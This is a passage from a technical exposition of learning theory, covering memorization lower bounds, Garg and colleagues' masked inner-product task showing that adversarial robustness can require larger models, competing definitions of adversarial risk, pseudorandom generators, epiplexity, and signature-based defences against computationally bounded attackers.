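where X is the training set, M is the model, D is the distribution that produces labelled examples and H is Shannon entropy. Imagine an observer who knows D completely but has not seen the training set. The measure is the number of bits by which reading the model reduces this observer's uncertainty about the training set. It leaves out everything in the model that follows from D alone. A learner that recovers P exactly in the inner-product task therefore scores zero, however long P is, because D already determines P.

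With n examples of d bits each, the training set has at most about nd bits of entropy. Brown and colleagues show that for certain tasks, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best achievable from n examples must have I(X; M | D) at least a constant times nd. A model with at most 2^p possible values has at most p bits of entropy, so I(X; M | D) is at most p, and p must also be at least a constant times nd. The argument involves no attacker and no limit on computing time.

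The first task is a simplified version of predicting the next word. The data come from many subpopulations, each with its own hidden reference string of d random bits. Each example gives its subpopulation's number and the beginning of the reference string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. The label is the next bit, which may also be flipped. If there are n equally likely subpopulations and n examples, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation.

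For such a lone example, the learner has seen one stretch of the reference string and cannot predict which bit it will need for a test input, so it has to keep nearly all of them. It also cannot tell which bits are noise, so it has to keep the noise too. If noise flips one bit in ten, the pattern of flips in a 500-bit example has about 235 bits of Shannon entropy, all of it useless for prediction. As a learner's error approaches the optimum, its model must contain almost all the information in these lone examples.

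A version with one subpopulation and no noise shows how storage trades against accuracy. Let h(q) be the Shannon entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A learner whose error is at most ε above the optimum needs a model of at least

((d + 1)/2) · (1 − h(2ε))

bits. For d = 1,000 and an error five percentage points above the optimum, this is about 266 bits, compared with the example's average length of about 500. Each label here depends on a single bit of the string, so a model that stores half the bits gets about half the benefit. An inner-product label offers no such gradual trade, and the size bound for that task excludes even learners with a risk of 1/3.

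The second task is a simplified version of labelling images. Each of many clusters fixes the values of a few features, chosen at random, and the remaining features of each example are random bits. The label is the cluster's number. In the setting that Brown and colleagues analyse, if there are 10,000 features and 1,000 examples that are each the only one from their cluster, a cluster fixes roughly 350 features. A learner with only one example from a cluster cannot distinguish the fixed features from the random ones. Brown and colleagues prove that it must store a constant fraction of the information about all 10,000 features, and conjecture that it must store nearly all of it, as in the first task.

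They also trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on synthetic data from the cluster task. An attacker who could only query the trained classifiers recovered, on average, over 97% of the bits of the lone examples. The theorem does not imply that such an attack is feasible, since information may be in a model but hard to extract.

The cluster task requires a large model because data is scarce. With about log d examples from a cluster, a learner can identify the fixed features, because the others vary between examples. It then needs to store only about log(n/ε) of the fixed features per cluster, at about log d bits each. For n = 1,000 clusters, d = 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, this reduces storage from about 10 million bits to about 220,000, ignoring constant factors. Extra data can't produce such a saving in the inner-product task, because the rule is the random string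 P itself, which has no shorter description.

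## Why robustness can require more storage than accuracy

A model must store about α bits to predict inner-product labels accurately. Garg and colleagues make robustness require more storage by adding the mask string Q, which the model needs only under attack.

### The masked task

Each input has four parts:

[u₁], [u₂], m, Enc(m) + Q_u₂.

The message m consists of k random symbols of ℓ bits each, where ℓ is proportional to log λ. Enc(m) is its Reed–Solomon codeword of n symbols, so the code has rate R = k/n. Samplers use the short seeds u₁ and u₂ to select positions in the label string P and the mask string Q, respectively. The selected slice of the mask, Q_u₂, has nℓ bits, one mask symbol for each codeword symbol. The square brackets mean that each seed is encoded with its own error-correcting code, so an attacker within the budget cannot destroy it. The label is still ⟨m, P_u₁⟩ modulo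 2.

The code of straight lines modulo 11 gives a small example. The message (3, 2) has the codeword 5, 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. If the mask slice is 4, 1, 10, 6, 3, 0, 7, 9, the coded copy in the input is

9, 8, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 6.

Subtracting the codeword gives back the mask, so each training example reveals one slice of Q. Suppose Q has a billion bits and each example reveals 2,048 of them, at positions that behave as if they were random. Ten million examples then reveal all but one or two bits. The learner can therefore find Q without seeing an attack.

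A model that stores only P has to rely on the clear copy of m, so an attacker can flip its answer by flipping a single bit of m at a position where P_u₁ has a 1.

A model that has stored both strings can compute the label without the clear copy. It recovers the seeds, subtracts the right slice of Q from the coded copy, decodes the result to get m, and computes the label from m. If an attacker in the small example rewrites the message as (7, 5) and changes the fifth coded symbol from 5 to 1, subtracting the mask gives 5, 7, 9, 0, 9, 4, 6, 8, which agrees with the line 3 + 2x in seven of eight places. The attacker can change at most (1 − R)n/2 symbols, no more than the code can correct, so the method withstands every permitted attack. A robust model of α + β bits therefore exists, and an efficient learner can find it by solving linear equations.

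The coded copy reveals nothing about the message to someone who knows nothing about the mask, because any message could produce the same eight symbols under some mask. But a short model may store some information about the mask, so the proof has to show that this information is not enough to recover the message.

### Overwriting the message and adding noise

The attack in the proof has two steps. The attacker first overwrites the clear copy of m with random symbols, which uses k = Rn of the budget. It then picks (1 − 3R)n/2 random positions in the coded copy and puts a random symbol in each. The total is

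Rn + (1 − 3R)n/2 = (1 − R)n/2,

exactly the budget. An attacker can afford the first step only if R is at most 1/3, and the construction requires a rate below 1/3 so that some budget remains for noise.

This attacker does not need to know P, Q, the model or even the right label, so an efficient attacker can carry out this random attack as well as an unbounded one. The model's robust risk against either attacker is therefore at least its error rate under this attack.

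The noise is needed because the code has parity checks, which are fixed combinations of symbols that equal zero for every codeword. In the small code, the first symbol minus twice the second plus the third is always zero: 5 − 14 + 9 = 0. For the masked copy, the same combination gives 9 − 16 + 8 = 1, which is also its value for the mask alone, since 4 − 2 + 10 = 12 = 1 modulo 11. A model that had stored this number could distinguish the masked copy from random symbols. That alone would not reveal the message, but it would undermine the proof, which relies on the whole altered input looking random to a short model. If the noise puts a random symbol at any of the three positions, the check becomes useless.

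*Correcting Errors Without Leaking Partial Information* (Dodis and Smith, 2005) addresses the same obstacle in cryptography. Two people hold slightly different copies of a secret string, and one sends the other a public message for correcting the differences. The message can be the secret plus a random codeword, which has the same form as the masked copy here. If the linear code is fixed, an eavesdropper can always use its parity checks to compute certain combinations of the secret's bits. Dodis and Smith knew of no explicit code that avoided such leaks and could be decoded efficiently, so they had the sender choose the code at random from a family. In the masked task, the code stays fixed and the attacker's noise makes the parity checks unreliable.

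### Small-bias strings

A parity test checks whether a chosen set of bits in a random string contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The string's bias on that test is the absolute difference between the probabilities of even and odd. A string is ε-small-biased if its bias is at most ε on every test that includes at least one bit. A uniformly random string has bias 0 on all of these tests. A random codeword of a linear code has bias 1 on the code's parity checks, because the result is always the same.

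Garg and colleagues show that random symbols at s random positions reduce the bias of a Reed–Solomon codeword to at most (1 − R)^s. Their proof separates tests by how many symbols each test involves.

A random codeword passes any test that involves at most k symbols. A polynomial of degree at most k − 1 can take any values at k points, so any k symbols of the codeword are uniformly random and the bias is 0. A parity check of the line code, where k = 2, must therefore involve at least three symbols.

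A test on more than k symbols might be a parity check, whose result becomes uniformly random if the noise hits any symbol in the test. The test can show bias only if all s noisy positions miss it. Because the test covers more than a fraction R of the positions, this happens with probability at most (1 − R)^s.

### The masking lemma

After the attack, the coded copy is the sum of a noisy codeword and a mask slice, about which a short model may store partial information. The masking lemma, which Garg and colleagues adapt from Dodis and Smith, gives conditions under which this sum looks random even if neither part does by itself.

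Let X be a random string of nℓ bits with min-entropy at least nℓ − Δ, so that Δ is its shortfall from complete uncertainty. Let Y be an independent, ε-small-biased string of the same length. Then the statistical distance between X + Y and a uniformly random string is at most

½ · 2^(Δ/2) · ε.

Each bit of shortfall raises this limit by a factor of √2, and a small enough ε can make up for it.

The proof extends the argument behind the extraction theorem from one parity to all of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a string's distance from uniform is at most half the square root of the sum of its squared biases over all tests that pick at least one bit. The bias of X + Y on a test is the bias of X times the bias of Y, because the two strings are independent and the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. Each squared bias of X + Y is therefore at most ε² times that of X.

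We still need to bound the sum of the squared biases of X. As in the extraction theorem, each squared bias comes from comparing two independent draws of X, and only equal draws contribute to the sum. Equal draws agree on all 2^(nℓ) tests, so the sum is 2^(nℓ) times the collision probability of X. That probability is at most 2^(−(nℓ − Δ)), so the sum is at most 2^Δ. Multiplying this bound by ε², taking the square root and halving gives the lemma.

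### A model that stores too little of the mask

Now let Q be a truly random string of β bits (the pseudorandom version needs a further step), and let the learner's model have at most cβ/log λ bits, for a small constant c. The slice of Q in a test input can fall short of full min-entropy for three reasons. The model itself removes at most a fraction c/log λ of the min-entropy of Q. Passing from the average over models to the model actually produced costs the same fraction again, except with negligible probability. The sampler may lose another such fraction, since the designer can choose it to be that accurate. In a slice of nℓ bits, the total shortfall is then at most

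Δ = 3cnℓ/log λ.

Since ℓ is proportional to log λ, this is proportional to cn. The noisy codeword has a bias of at most (1 − R)^((1 − 3R)n/2), which shrinks exponentially in n. By the masking lemma, the altered coded copy is close to uniform if

c < (log λ / 3ℓ) · (1 − 3R) · log(1/(1 − R)).

With ℓ = log λ and R = 1/4, c must be below about 0.035. The attacker has also replaced the clear copy with random symbols, so the model cannot distinguish the altered input from two intact seeds followed by random symbols. Garg and colleagues conclude that the model can only guess the label, and they state that its risk under attack is above 3/8.

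This last step needs more care than it gets in the printed proof, because an input can look random and still determine the label. In the line code, twice the first symbol minus the second always equals the first number of the message (here, 10 − 7 = 3). If the label depended only on that number, a model that had stored the same combination of the mask, 8 − 1 = 7, could compute 18 − 8 = 10 from the masked copy and subtract 7 to get 3. The small-bias property does not rule this out, because the two codeword symbols are uniformly random. The proof also fixes P in advance, and the claim is false for some choices of P. If P were all zeros, every label would be 0 and a model of size 0 would always be right.

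Drawing P at random along with Q closes the gap. The slice P_u₁ is then equally likely to be any string of kℓ bits, and each parity test on the codeword matches the label for only one of these strings. At most 2^n · 2^(ℓk/2) tests involve k/2 symbols or fewer, so the chance that any of them matches the label is at most 2^(n − ℓk/2). This bound goes to zero as λ grows, because ℓ grows and k is a fixed fraction of n. A test that matches the label therefore almost always involves more than k/2 symbols, and the probability that s noisy positions all miss those symbols is at most (1 − R/2)^s.

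The proof of the masking lemma, applied only to tests that match the label, then limits the predictor's probability of being right to

1/2 + ½ · 2^(Δ/2) · (1 − R/2)^s.

The model may even contain all of P, since P is independent of Q and carries no information about the mask. The theorem therefore still holds, at worst with a smaller c.

### How much of the mask the proof accounts for

The bound of cβ/log λ bits is smaller than the Θ(β) bits (β up to constant factors) in the informal summary by Garg and colleagues. If λ = 1,000, the label string has a million bits and the mask string has a billion, the bound with c = 0.035 is about 3.5 million bits. This is larger than the label string but almost 300 times smaller than the mask.

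A code of realistic length shows where the loss comes from. With R = 1/4, n = 256 and 8-bit symbols, the message has 64 symbols and the attacker's budget is 96 changes. Overwriting the message uses 64 of them, which leaves 32 for noise. The bias of the noisy codeword is at most (3/4)^32, or about 10^-4, and the slice of the mask has 2,048 bits.

The masking lemma puts the altered copy within ½ · 2^(Δ/2) · 10^-4 of uniform. This limit reaches 1/2, where it no longer excludes a perfect predictor, at a shortfall of about 27 bits. The argument thus tolerates ignorance of the mask that is incomplete by at most 1.3% of the slice. For a mask of a billion bits, that corresponds to a model of 13 million bits, before any allowance for the sampler or for exceptional models. Counting the tests that match the label lowers the tolerance further, to about 16 bits or 0.8%. (In this example such a test involves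 at least 41 symbols, except with a probability of about 2^-36.)

At these sizes, the proof rules out only models far smaller than Q. It does not show whether a model a tenth as long as the mask could be robust.

A longer code does not raise the tolerated fraction. The noise replaces whole symbols, so the tolerated shortfall grows in proportion to the number of symbols, n, while the slice has nℓ bits. At R = 1/4, the tolerated fraction is about 0.104/ℓ. A Reed–Solomon codeword cannot have more symbols than there are possible symbol values, so codewords of more than 256 symbols need symbols longer than 8 bits. With 16-bit symbols, the fraction falls to 0.65%. Changing the rate helps only a little, since the best choice, R ≈ 0.175, raises the constant from 0.104 to about 0.132.

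Dodis and Smith encountered a similar loss when they converted Reed–Solomon codes to binary strings, and avoided it by using algebraic-geometric codes, which can be long even when their symbols have a fixed length. Garg and colleagues do not pursue this approach, but such a code might also remove the factor log λ from the robust bound, since ℓ would no longer grow.

### What counts as a successful attack

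The bound also depends on how a successful attack is defined. Robust risk compares f(x′) with h(x), the correct label of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this the corrupted-instance definition and distinguish it from two others. Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer (f(x′) ≠ f(x)). Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if the model mislabels the altered input (f(x′) ≠ h(x′)).

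Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition because it gives zero risk under attack to a model that is right about every possible input, whereas the other two definitions can assign that model a high risk. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) prefers the same definition, which it calls "exact in the ball", for the same reason. It acknowledges that the corrupted-instance definition is easier to evaluate, because it requires only the label of the original input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition because altered inputs usually come without labels. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), researchers have studied the error-region definition much less than the corrupted-instance one.

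The choice of definition can greatly affect how robust a model appears, even on simple problems. Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on rules that output 1 only if certain input bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, the model checks those 5 and 45 others, and inputs are uniformly random. Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker must change the model's answer, which usually means setting all 50 of its bits to 1 and takes about 25 changes on average. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only needs an input that the model gets wrong, and can usually get one by setting the true rule's 5 bits to 1, which takes about 2.5 changes on average. The model therefore looks about ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition.

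On the masked task, the error-region definition has the opposite effect and makes a short model look robust. None of these papers considers this task, but the result follows from the definitions. The correct label depends on the clear copy of m, so it changes when the attacker overwrites that copy. A model that stores P and reads the clear copy applies the same rule, so it labels every altered input correctly.

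This holds approximately even if the stored copy of P has a few wrong bits. When the slice P_u₁ includes a wrong bit, the model errs on half of all messages, and an attacker can always turn the message into one of those by changing a single symbol. No attack works if the slice has no wrong bits, so the risk under attack is exactly twice the ordinary risk. About α bits are therefore enough for both accuracy and robustness.

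A stricter definition, which Diochnos and colleagues attribute to Suggala and co-authors, counts an attack as successful only if the model misclassifies x′ and the correct label has not changed. The result is the same, because no attack can succeed against a model that follows the true rule.

Requiring only that a model's predictions stay the same sets no minimum size, because a model that always answers 0 never changes its answer. The bound returns if the model must also be accurate. When f(x) = h(x), an altered input x′ has f(x′) ≠ f(x) exactly when f(x′) ≠ h(x), so robust risk is at most the ordinary risk plus the prediction-change risk. Since a short model has high robust risk under the bound, one with ordinary risk near zero must have high prediction-change risk.

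| An attack succeeds if | Bits an efficient learner's model needs on the masked task |
|---|---|
| f(x′) ≠ h(x) | more than cβ/log λ |
| f(x′) ≠ f(x), with accuracy also required | more than cβ/log λ |
| f(x′) ≠ f(x), with no other requirement | 0 |
| f(x′) ≠ h(x′) | about α |
| f(x′) ≠ h(x′) and h(x′) = h(x) | about α |

Garg and colleagues (2019) point out that the comparisons with h(x), with h(x′) and with both are equivalent for natural data such as images or voice, where small changes do not alter the right label. But in the masked task, changing one symbol of the clear copy can flip the label, so the rule that defines the labels has a robust risk close to 1 under the definition used in the size bound.

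Whether that is a defect depends on what the input represents. If m is a sensor reading sent over an unreliable line, tampering with the transmission doesn't change the reading, so h(x) is the right standard. If the clear copy is itself the thing to classify, overwriting it creates a different object with a different label, and a model that reports the new label is correct.

A small change to the task would make the bound independent of this choice. The true rule could ignore the clear copy, remove the mask from the coded copy, decode m and compute the label from that. Labels on unaltered inputs would stay the same, so a model with only P would still be accurate. No attack within the budget could change the true label, so h(x′) would equal h(x), and comparing with h(x), with h(x′) or with both would give the same result. But the true rule would then depend on Q as well as P, and the task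 would have to pair each distribution with rules that use the same mask. Garg and colleagues instead allow any rule in their collection to be paired with any distribution.

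## Efficient learners and pseudorandom strings

A truly random string almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so the bounds for random P and Q apply to every learner, no matter how long it computes. To separate efficient learners from unbounded ones, Garg and colleagues expand P and Q from two random seeds of λ bits each. These seeds are a short description of the strings, but they are hard to find.

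Pseudorandom generators do the expanding. For a generator G with outputs of α bits, and for every efficient algorithm A that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(y) = 1]|

must be negligible, where s is a random seed and y is a truly random string of α bits. Negligible means that the difference eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ² and every other inverse power of λ.

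With λ = 100 and α = 10,000, G can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^10,000 strings of length α, so the size lemma gives no information about models of 100 bits or more. Yet no efficient test can detect that nearly all strings are missing. Equivalently, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of the output from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing.

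### Storing seeds or storing strings

A computationally unbounded learner can search for the two seeds. Each pair of candidate seeds defines a model that expands both seeds and uses the resulting strings in place of P and Q to make predictions. There are 2^(2λ) such models, and one of them predicts correctly on every permitted alteration of every input. The learner outputs a pair of seeds whose model makes no robust errors on the training data.

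Garg and colleagues show that this works on new inputs by using a theorem about finite collections of models from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018). The counting argument is the same as for wrong candidates for P, with robust errors in place of ordinary ones. For λ = 100, there are 2^200 candidates, and with 15,000 examples the chance that any candidate with a robust risk above 1% survives is below one in 80,000. The obstacle is the search itself, since going through 2^100 seeds at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years.

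An efficient learner can use the same approach with the strings as the unknowns, which gives 2^(α+β) candidate models. In general, checking a model for robust errors means considering every alteration of every training example, which may be infeasible. Here the learner only needs to fit the unaltered data by linear algebra, because a model whose strings match an example's mask slice and label is also right about all permitted alterations of that example. For α = 10,000 and β = 1,000,000, a robust risk of 1% again requires about 70 million examples.

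### A small model would break the generator

Suppose an efficient learner had a model size of at most α/2 and an average risk below 1/3 when P comes from a generator. Then the following procedure, which starts from a string P of unknown origin, would efficiently distinguish the generator's output from random strings.

1. Draw a random seed for the mask and expand it into Q.
2. Draw training inputs and use P to compute their labels.
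3. Run the learner on these examples to get a model f.
4. Draw one more input x, compute its label from P, and output 1 if f(x) is right and 0 if it is wrong.

No step uses the seed of P. If P came from the generator, the examples have the same distribution as in the real task, so the procedure outputs 1 with probability above 2/3. If P is truly random, the bound for random strings applies. The learner's risk is then above 3/8, and the procedure outputs 1 with probability below 5/8. The two probabilities differ by more than 1/24, or about four percentage points, which is not negligible. Such a learner would break the generator, so it cannot exist for large λ. (Garg and colleagues write that the procedure outputs 1 with probability equal to the risk, when it is one minus the risk. The size of the difference is the same either way.)

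The proof does not show that P has any min-entropy given a short model. The first 5,000 bits of P typically determine a 100-bit seed, which determines the other 5,000 bits. Someone with unlimited time could work out those remaining bits from the model, but an efficient predictor cannot.

The unbounded learner that searches for seeds is always right on pseudorandom strings. On a truly random string, it finds a matching seed with probability at most 2^-9,900, and otherwise has to guess. The procedure can therefore use this learner to tell the two kinds of string apart. This doesn't contradict the generator's security, because a generator only has to withstand efficient tests. A learner that stores all of P succeeds on both kinds of string, so the procedure detects no difference.

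### Including the attack in the test

The robust bound requires a similar test for the mask. The test takes a string Q of β bits, builds training inputs from it, runs the learner and draws a fresh input x. It must then determine whether the model withstands an attack on x.

The test cannot try every permitted alteration, because a message of 64 symbols of 8 bits each has 2^512 ways to overwrite the clear copy alone. Instead, the test runs the noise attack on x to produce x′ and reports whether f(x′) equals the label of x. This takes little more time than writing out the input.

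A model with robust risk below 1/3 is right with probability above 2/3 under any attack, including this one. With a truly random mask, a model of at most cβ/log λ bits is right with probability below 5/8. The difference would again give a way to break the generator. This argument extends the bound from random masks to pseudorandom ones only because the attack does not take exponential time.

The printed version of this step compares ordinary risks. The accompanying claim about random masks would then be false, because a model that stores only P makes no errors on unaltered inputs. Both claims have to use the risk under the noise attack.

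One must also replace P with a random string, because the repaired proof of the robust bound draws P at random, while the real task expands it from a seed. One can replace the two strings in turn, using what cryptographers call a hybrid argument. The first step replaces the pseudorandom P with a random one, while the test generates Q from its own seed. The second step replaces the pseudorandom Q with a random one, while the test draws P at random. Each step changes the learner's success under the noise attack by a negligible amount, so the total change is also negligible.

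### The bounds for λ = 100

For the first task with λ = 100, α = λ² = 10,000 and β = λ³ = 1,000,000, the formulas give these model sizes:

| Learner | Goal | Bits necessary | Bits sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Accuracy | no bound proved | λ = 100 |
| Unbounded | Robustness | no bound proved | 2λ = 200 |
| Efficient | Accuracy | more than α/2 = 5,000 | α = 10,000 |
| Efficient | Robustness | more than cβ/log λ ≈ 5,300 | α + β = 1,010,000 |

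The last row uses c = 0.035, roughly the largest value the proof allows at a code rate of 1/4. The lower bound for robustness is then smaller than the 10,000 bits that suffice for accuracy, so at these values the formulas do not show that robustness needs a larger model. They show it only when β is above α log λ/c, or about 1.9 million. With β = λ⁴, or 100 million, the lower bound rises to about 530,000 bits, more than 50 times what suffices for accuracy. The theorem allows β to be any polynomial in λ, so one can always choose a large enough β.

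For an unbounded learner, no lower bound proportional to λ can hold for every generator. A generator may ignore half of its seed and still be secure, in which case half the bits are enough.

The theorems are asymptotic, and λ = 100 may be too small for them to apply. A bound for a fixed size would need a generator with a known level of security. The test runs the learner on all its training data, so a bound for learners that see 70 million examples would need a generator that withstands tests long enough to process that many examples.

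### Assumptions about time and hardness

The bounds assume that one-way functions exist. By a classical theorem that Garg and colleagues cite, any one-way function yields generators with output of any chosen polynomial length in λ. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could invert both generators on typical outputs, at least for infinitely many λ. An efficient learner could then recover the seeds from the strings, so 2λ bits would be enough for it too.

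The number of examples must also be polynomial in λ, because Garg and colleagues let an efficient learner's running time grow with the size of its training set. Given 2^λ examples, such a learner would have time to try every seed.

The model must also be efficient, because the test runs it on a fresh input. Garg and colleagues' definition of an efficient learner limits only training time. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, states the usual convention that a learner runs in time t only if its models can also be evaluated in time t.

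The bound would fail without this condition. Suppose 220 random parity tests are fixed in advance. For λ = 100 there are fewer than 2^200 pairs of different generator outputs, and each pair agrees on all the tests with probability 2^-220, so the chance that some pair agrees on all of them is below one in a million. An efficient learner that has recovered P from the data could store only P's 220 test results. A slow predictor could then recover P by trying every seed until one gave a string with the same results. Doing the same for Q would bring the whole robust model to 440 bits.

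### Tasks where a larger model does not help

Earlier research had found tasks on which an efficient learner cannot produce a robust model of any size. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a model must distinguish random strings from the outputs of a generator that has a trapdoor. The trapdoor is a secret key, here the two prime factors of a large number N. Anyone who knows the factors can recognise the generator's outputs efficiently, but nobody else can if squares modulo N are hard to recognise, which is a standard assumption.

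An extra coordinate in each input reveals the label, so ordinary learning is easy. Once an attacker overwrites that coordinate, an efficiently trained model does little better than guessing. A short robust model exists, since it only has to contain the factors, but an efficient learner cannot find it.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out a weakness in this construction in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. The trapdoor recognises intact outputs but does not repair altered ones. The only known efficient way to use it is to try every possible set of altered bits, which is feasible only if the number of altered bits stays constant as the inputs grow.

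Their own task avoids the problem with an error-correcting code, and needs only one-way functions. It uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which a short key k determines and whose values look random to anyone without the key. An input with label b has the form

b, Enc(x, F_k(x) + b),

with addition modulo 2. The attacker overwrites the clear bit b. Someone with the key can decode the rest, even after an eighth of its bits have changed, and compare the last bit with F_k(x). A learner without the key would have to predict F_k at a new point x, which is infeasible.

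The masked task is built much like the task of Degwekar and colleagues, with a clear copy for ordinary use and a coded copy for use under attack, but its hidden string is far shorter. In the task of Degwekar and colleagues, the hidden string is the full table of F_k, which has 2^99 entries if x has 99 bits. The training data reveal almost none of these entries, and no model could store them all. The mask string has only polynomial length, so a model can store all of it. A larger model therefore helps on the masked task but not on the other. Garg and colleagues set aside unlearnable tasks of the latter kind, remarking that an efficient learner could be said to need infinitely many parameters for them.

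Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse for their kind of task. If a robust model exists but one efficient attack defeats every efficient learner, then one-way functions exist. The proof applies the attack to inputs of both labels. The robust model can still tell the two groups apart, so their distributions are far from each other, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. Such a pair of distributions was already known to yield a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if natural tasks such as image classification gave rise to cryptography, and they suggest optimistically that efficient robust learners for such tasks may exist but be undiscovered. They add that their demanding definition of hardness weakens the converse, and they do not know how to obtain one-way functions if the attack may depend on the model.

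This converse does not cover gaps in model size, because it assumes that every efficient learner fails, and on the masked task an efficient learner succeeds if it can store enough. Neither Degwekar and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues showed that a size gap between efficient and unbounded learners implies one-way functions. Garg and colleagues (2019) did prove that if limiting the attacker's computing time gives a nontrivial gain in robustness, then some problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, are hard to solve.

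The other hardness result in this line of work restricts how the learner uses data. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents two tasks that are intractable to learn robustly. The hardness of one relies on a cryptographic assumption. The other is hard in the statistical query model, where a learner can ask for approximate averages over the data but never sees individual examples. In the 2018 version, Bubeck and colleagues prove that such a learner needs exponentially many queries to learn their task robustly, even if the averages are exponentially precise.

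They note that very few problems this hard can be solved efficiently by other means, and that the known exceptions all involve linear equations over finite fields. Inner-product labels are one such exception. The efficient learner for the masked task uses Gaussian elimination, which works with individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues count stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, as a statistical query method. A network trained this way may therefore fail on the masked task even if it is large enough to store both strings.

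### Information for an observer with limited time

Shannon entropy and min-entropy both give a pseudorandom string of 10,000 bits no more than the 100 bits of its seed. Finzi and colleagues propose measures that depend on the observer's computing time. They consider programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to possible data. The best program minimises the sum

(length of the program) + (average surprisal of the data under its probabilities).

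The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which is meant to capture learnable structure. The average surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, under polynomial time limits, a pseudorandom generator's n-bit output has time-bounded entropy within a small error of n and epiplexity close to a constant. The string therefore looks almost entirely random to an efficient observer, with hardly any structure to learn, but a model for the masked task has to store a string of this kind.

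Finzi and colleagues do not discuss robust learning, but one can apply their definitions to the labels of the simple inner-product task, where inputs are as long as P. This calculation treats the inputs as given and the seed of P as random. A short program can use linear algebra to predict labels from earlier examples. Its predictions are useless for about the first α examples, whose labels take one bit each to encode, and always correct after that. The time-bounded entropy of the labels is thus about α, while the epiplexity stays near a constant. The amount that an efficient learner has to store is therefore counted in the entropy rather than the epiplexity.

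If the seed is fixed before one chooses the program, the program can contain the seed and reproduce every label efficiently, with a length of only about λ bits plus a constant. The definition limits how long the program may run but not how long it takes to find, so it gives the size of an unbounded learner's model. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could allow only models that a given training procedure can reach, which would account for the learner's limits.

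One of Finzi and colleagues' practical estimates comes closer to this. It is the area between the curve of the model's average surprisal during training and that curve's final level. For the linear-algebra learner with α = 10,000, the curve stays at one bit for about 10,000 examples and then drops to zero, so the area is about 10,000 bits, the size of the string the learner stores. They caution that only a heuristic argument supports the way this estimate separates structure from noise, and that it usually gives a larger value than their more rigorous method.

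## Efficient and unbounded attackers

The random noise that defeats short models on the masked task takes almost no computing time, so limiting the attacker's time makes no difference there. A limit can matter a lot when damaging changes exist but are hard to find. Digital signatures can make them hard to find, as in the classifiers of Garg and colleagues (2019). Garg and colleagues (2022) used this idea to derive a bound on model size.

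### Digital signatures

A signature scheme has three efficient algorithms. The first generates a private signing key and a matching public verification key, the second uses the signing key to sign a message, and the third uses the verification key to check the signature. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker who knows the verification key and has seen one signed message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message.

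Lamport's scheme for signing a single bit shows how one-way functions make this possible. The signer picks two random strings s₀ and s₁ and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁), where f is a one-way function. The signature on the bit b is the string s_b, and anyone can check it by applying f and comparing the result with the published value. Someone who has seen s₀ and wants to sign a 1 must find a string that f maps to f(s₁), which no efficient algorithm can do. (Signing both bits would reveal both strings, so each key pair serves only once.)

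An unbounded attacker can try every string. For 128-bit strings, this takes up to 10 trillion years at a billion billion tries per second.

### Models that may flag tampering

Suppose a model errs on 5% of unaltered inputs, and an attacker who changes 20 bits can fool it on 60% of inputs. Garg and colleagues (2019) sign the content of each input and attach the signature to it. A new model first checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the new model answers as the old one would. Otherwise, it outputs a special symbol that flags the input as altered.

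Flagging an altered input counts as a successful defence, but flagging an unaltered one counts as an error, so a model that flags everything has a risk of 1.

An efficient attacker who changes x cannot forge the signature that the new content needs. Changing only the signature does not help, because the model gives the same answer as before or flags the input. The attacker therefore succeeds on little more than the 5% of inputs that the old model already gets wrong. An unbounded attacker makes the same 20-bit change as before and forges a matching signature. This works on at least 60% of inputs and needs a budget of 20 bits plus the length of the signature.

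The model needs the verification key to check signatures. If the whole task used a single key, the learner would have to receive it separately from the examples. Garg and colleagues point out that a learner allowed such extra information could just as well receive a robust classifier. They therefore generate a fresh key pair for every input and include the verification key in the input. An attacker could substitute its own key and use it to sign the altered content, so they encode the verification key with an error-correcting code that lets the model recover it despite any changes within the attacker's budget.

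If the encoded key has n bits, the model withstands efficient attackers who change a constant fraction of n bits, but an unbounded attacker needs only the original 20 changes plus a signature whose length is a power of log n. Signatures this short require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

The method works for any classification problem, but it changes the problem by requiring whoever produces the inputs to sign them, and objects such as stop signs carry no signature. Garg and colleagues leave open whether limits on the attacker's computing time can help with natural problems such as image classification.

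### Models that must always answer

A model that reads traffic signs for a moving car has to answer even if the image looks suspicious. For such cases, Garg and colleagues (2019) construct a task with two labels and no option to flag an input. Each input contains content x and a verification key, both encoded with error-correcting codes, and n copies of a string σ. The string is a valid signature on x if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. Their classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

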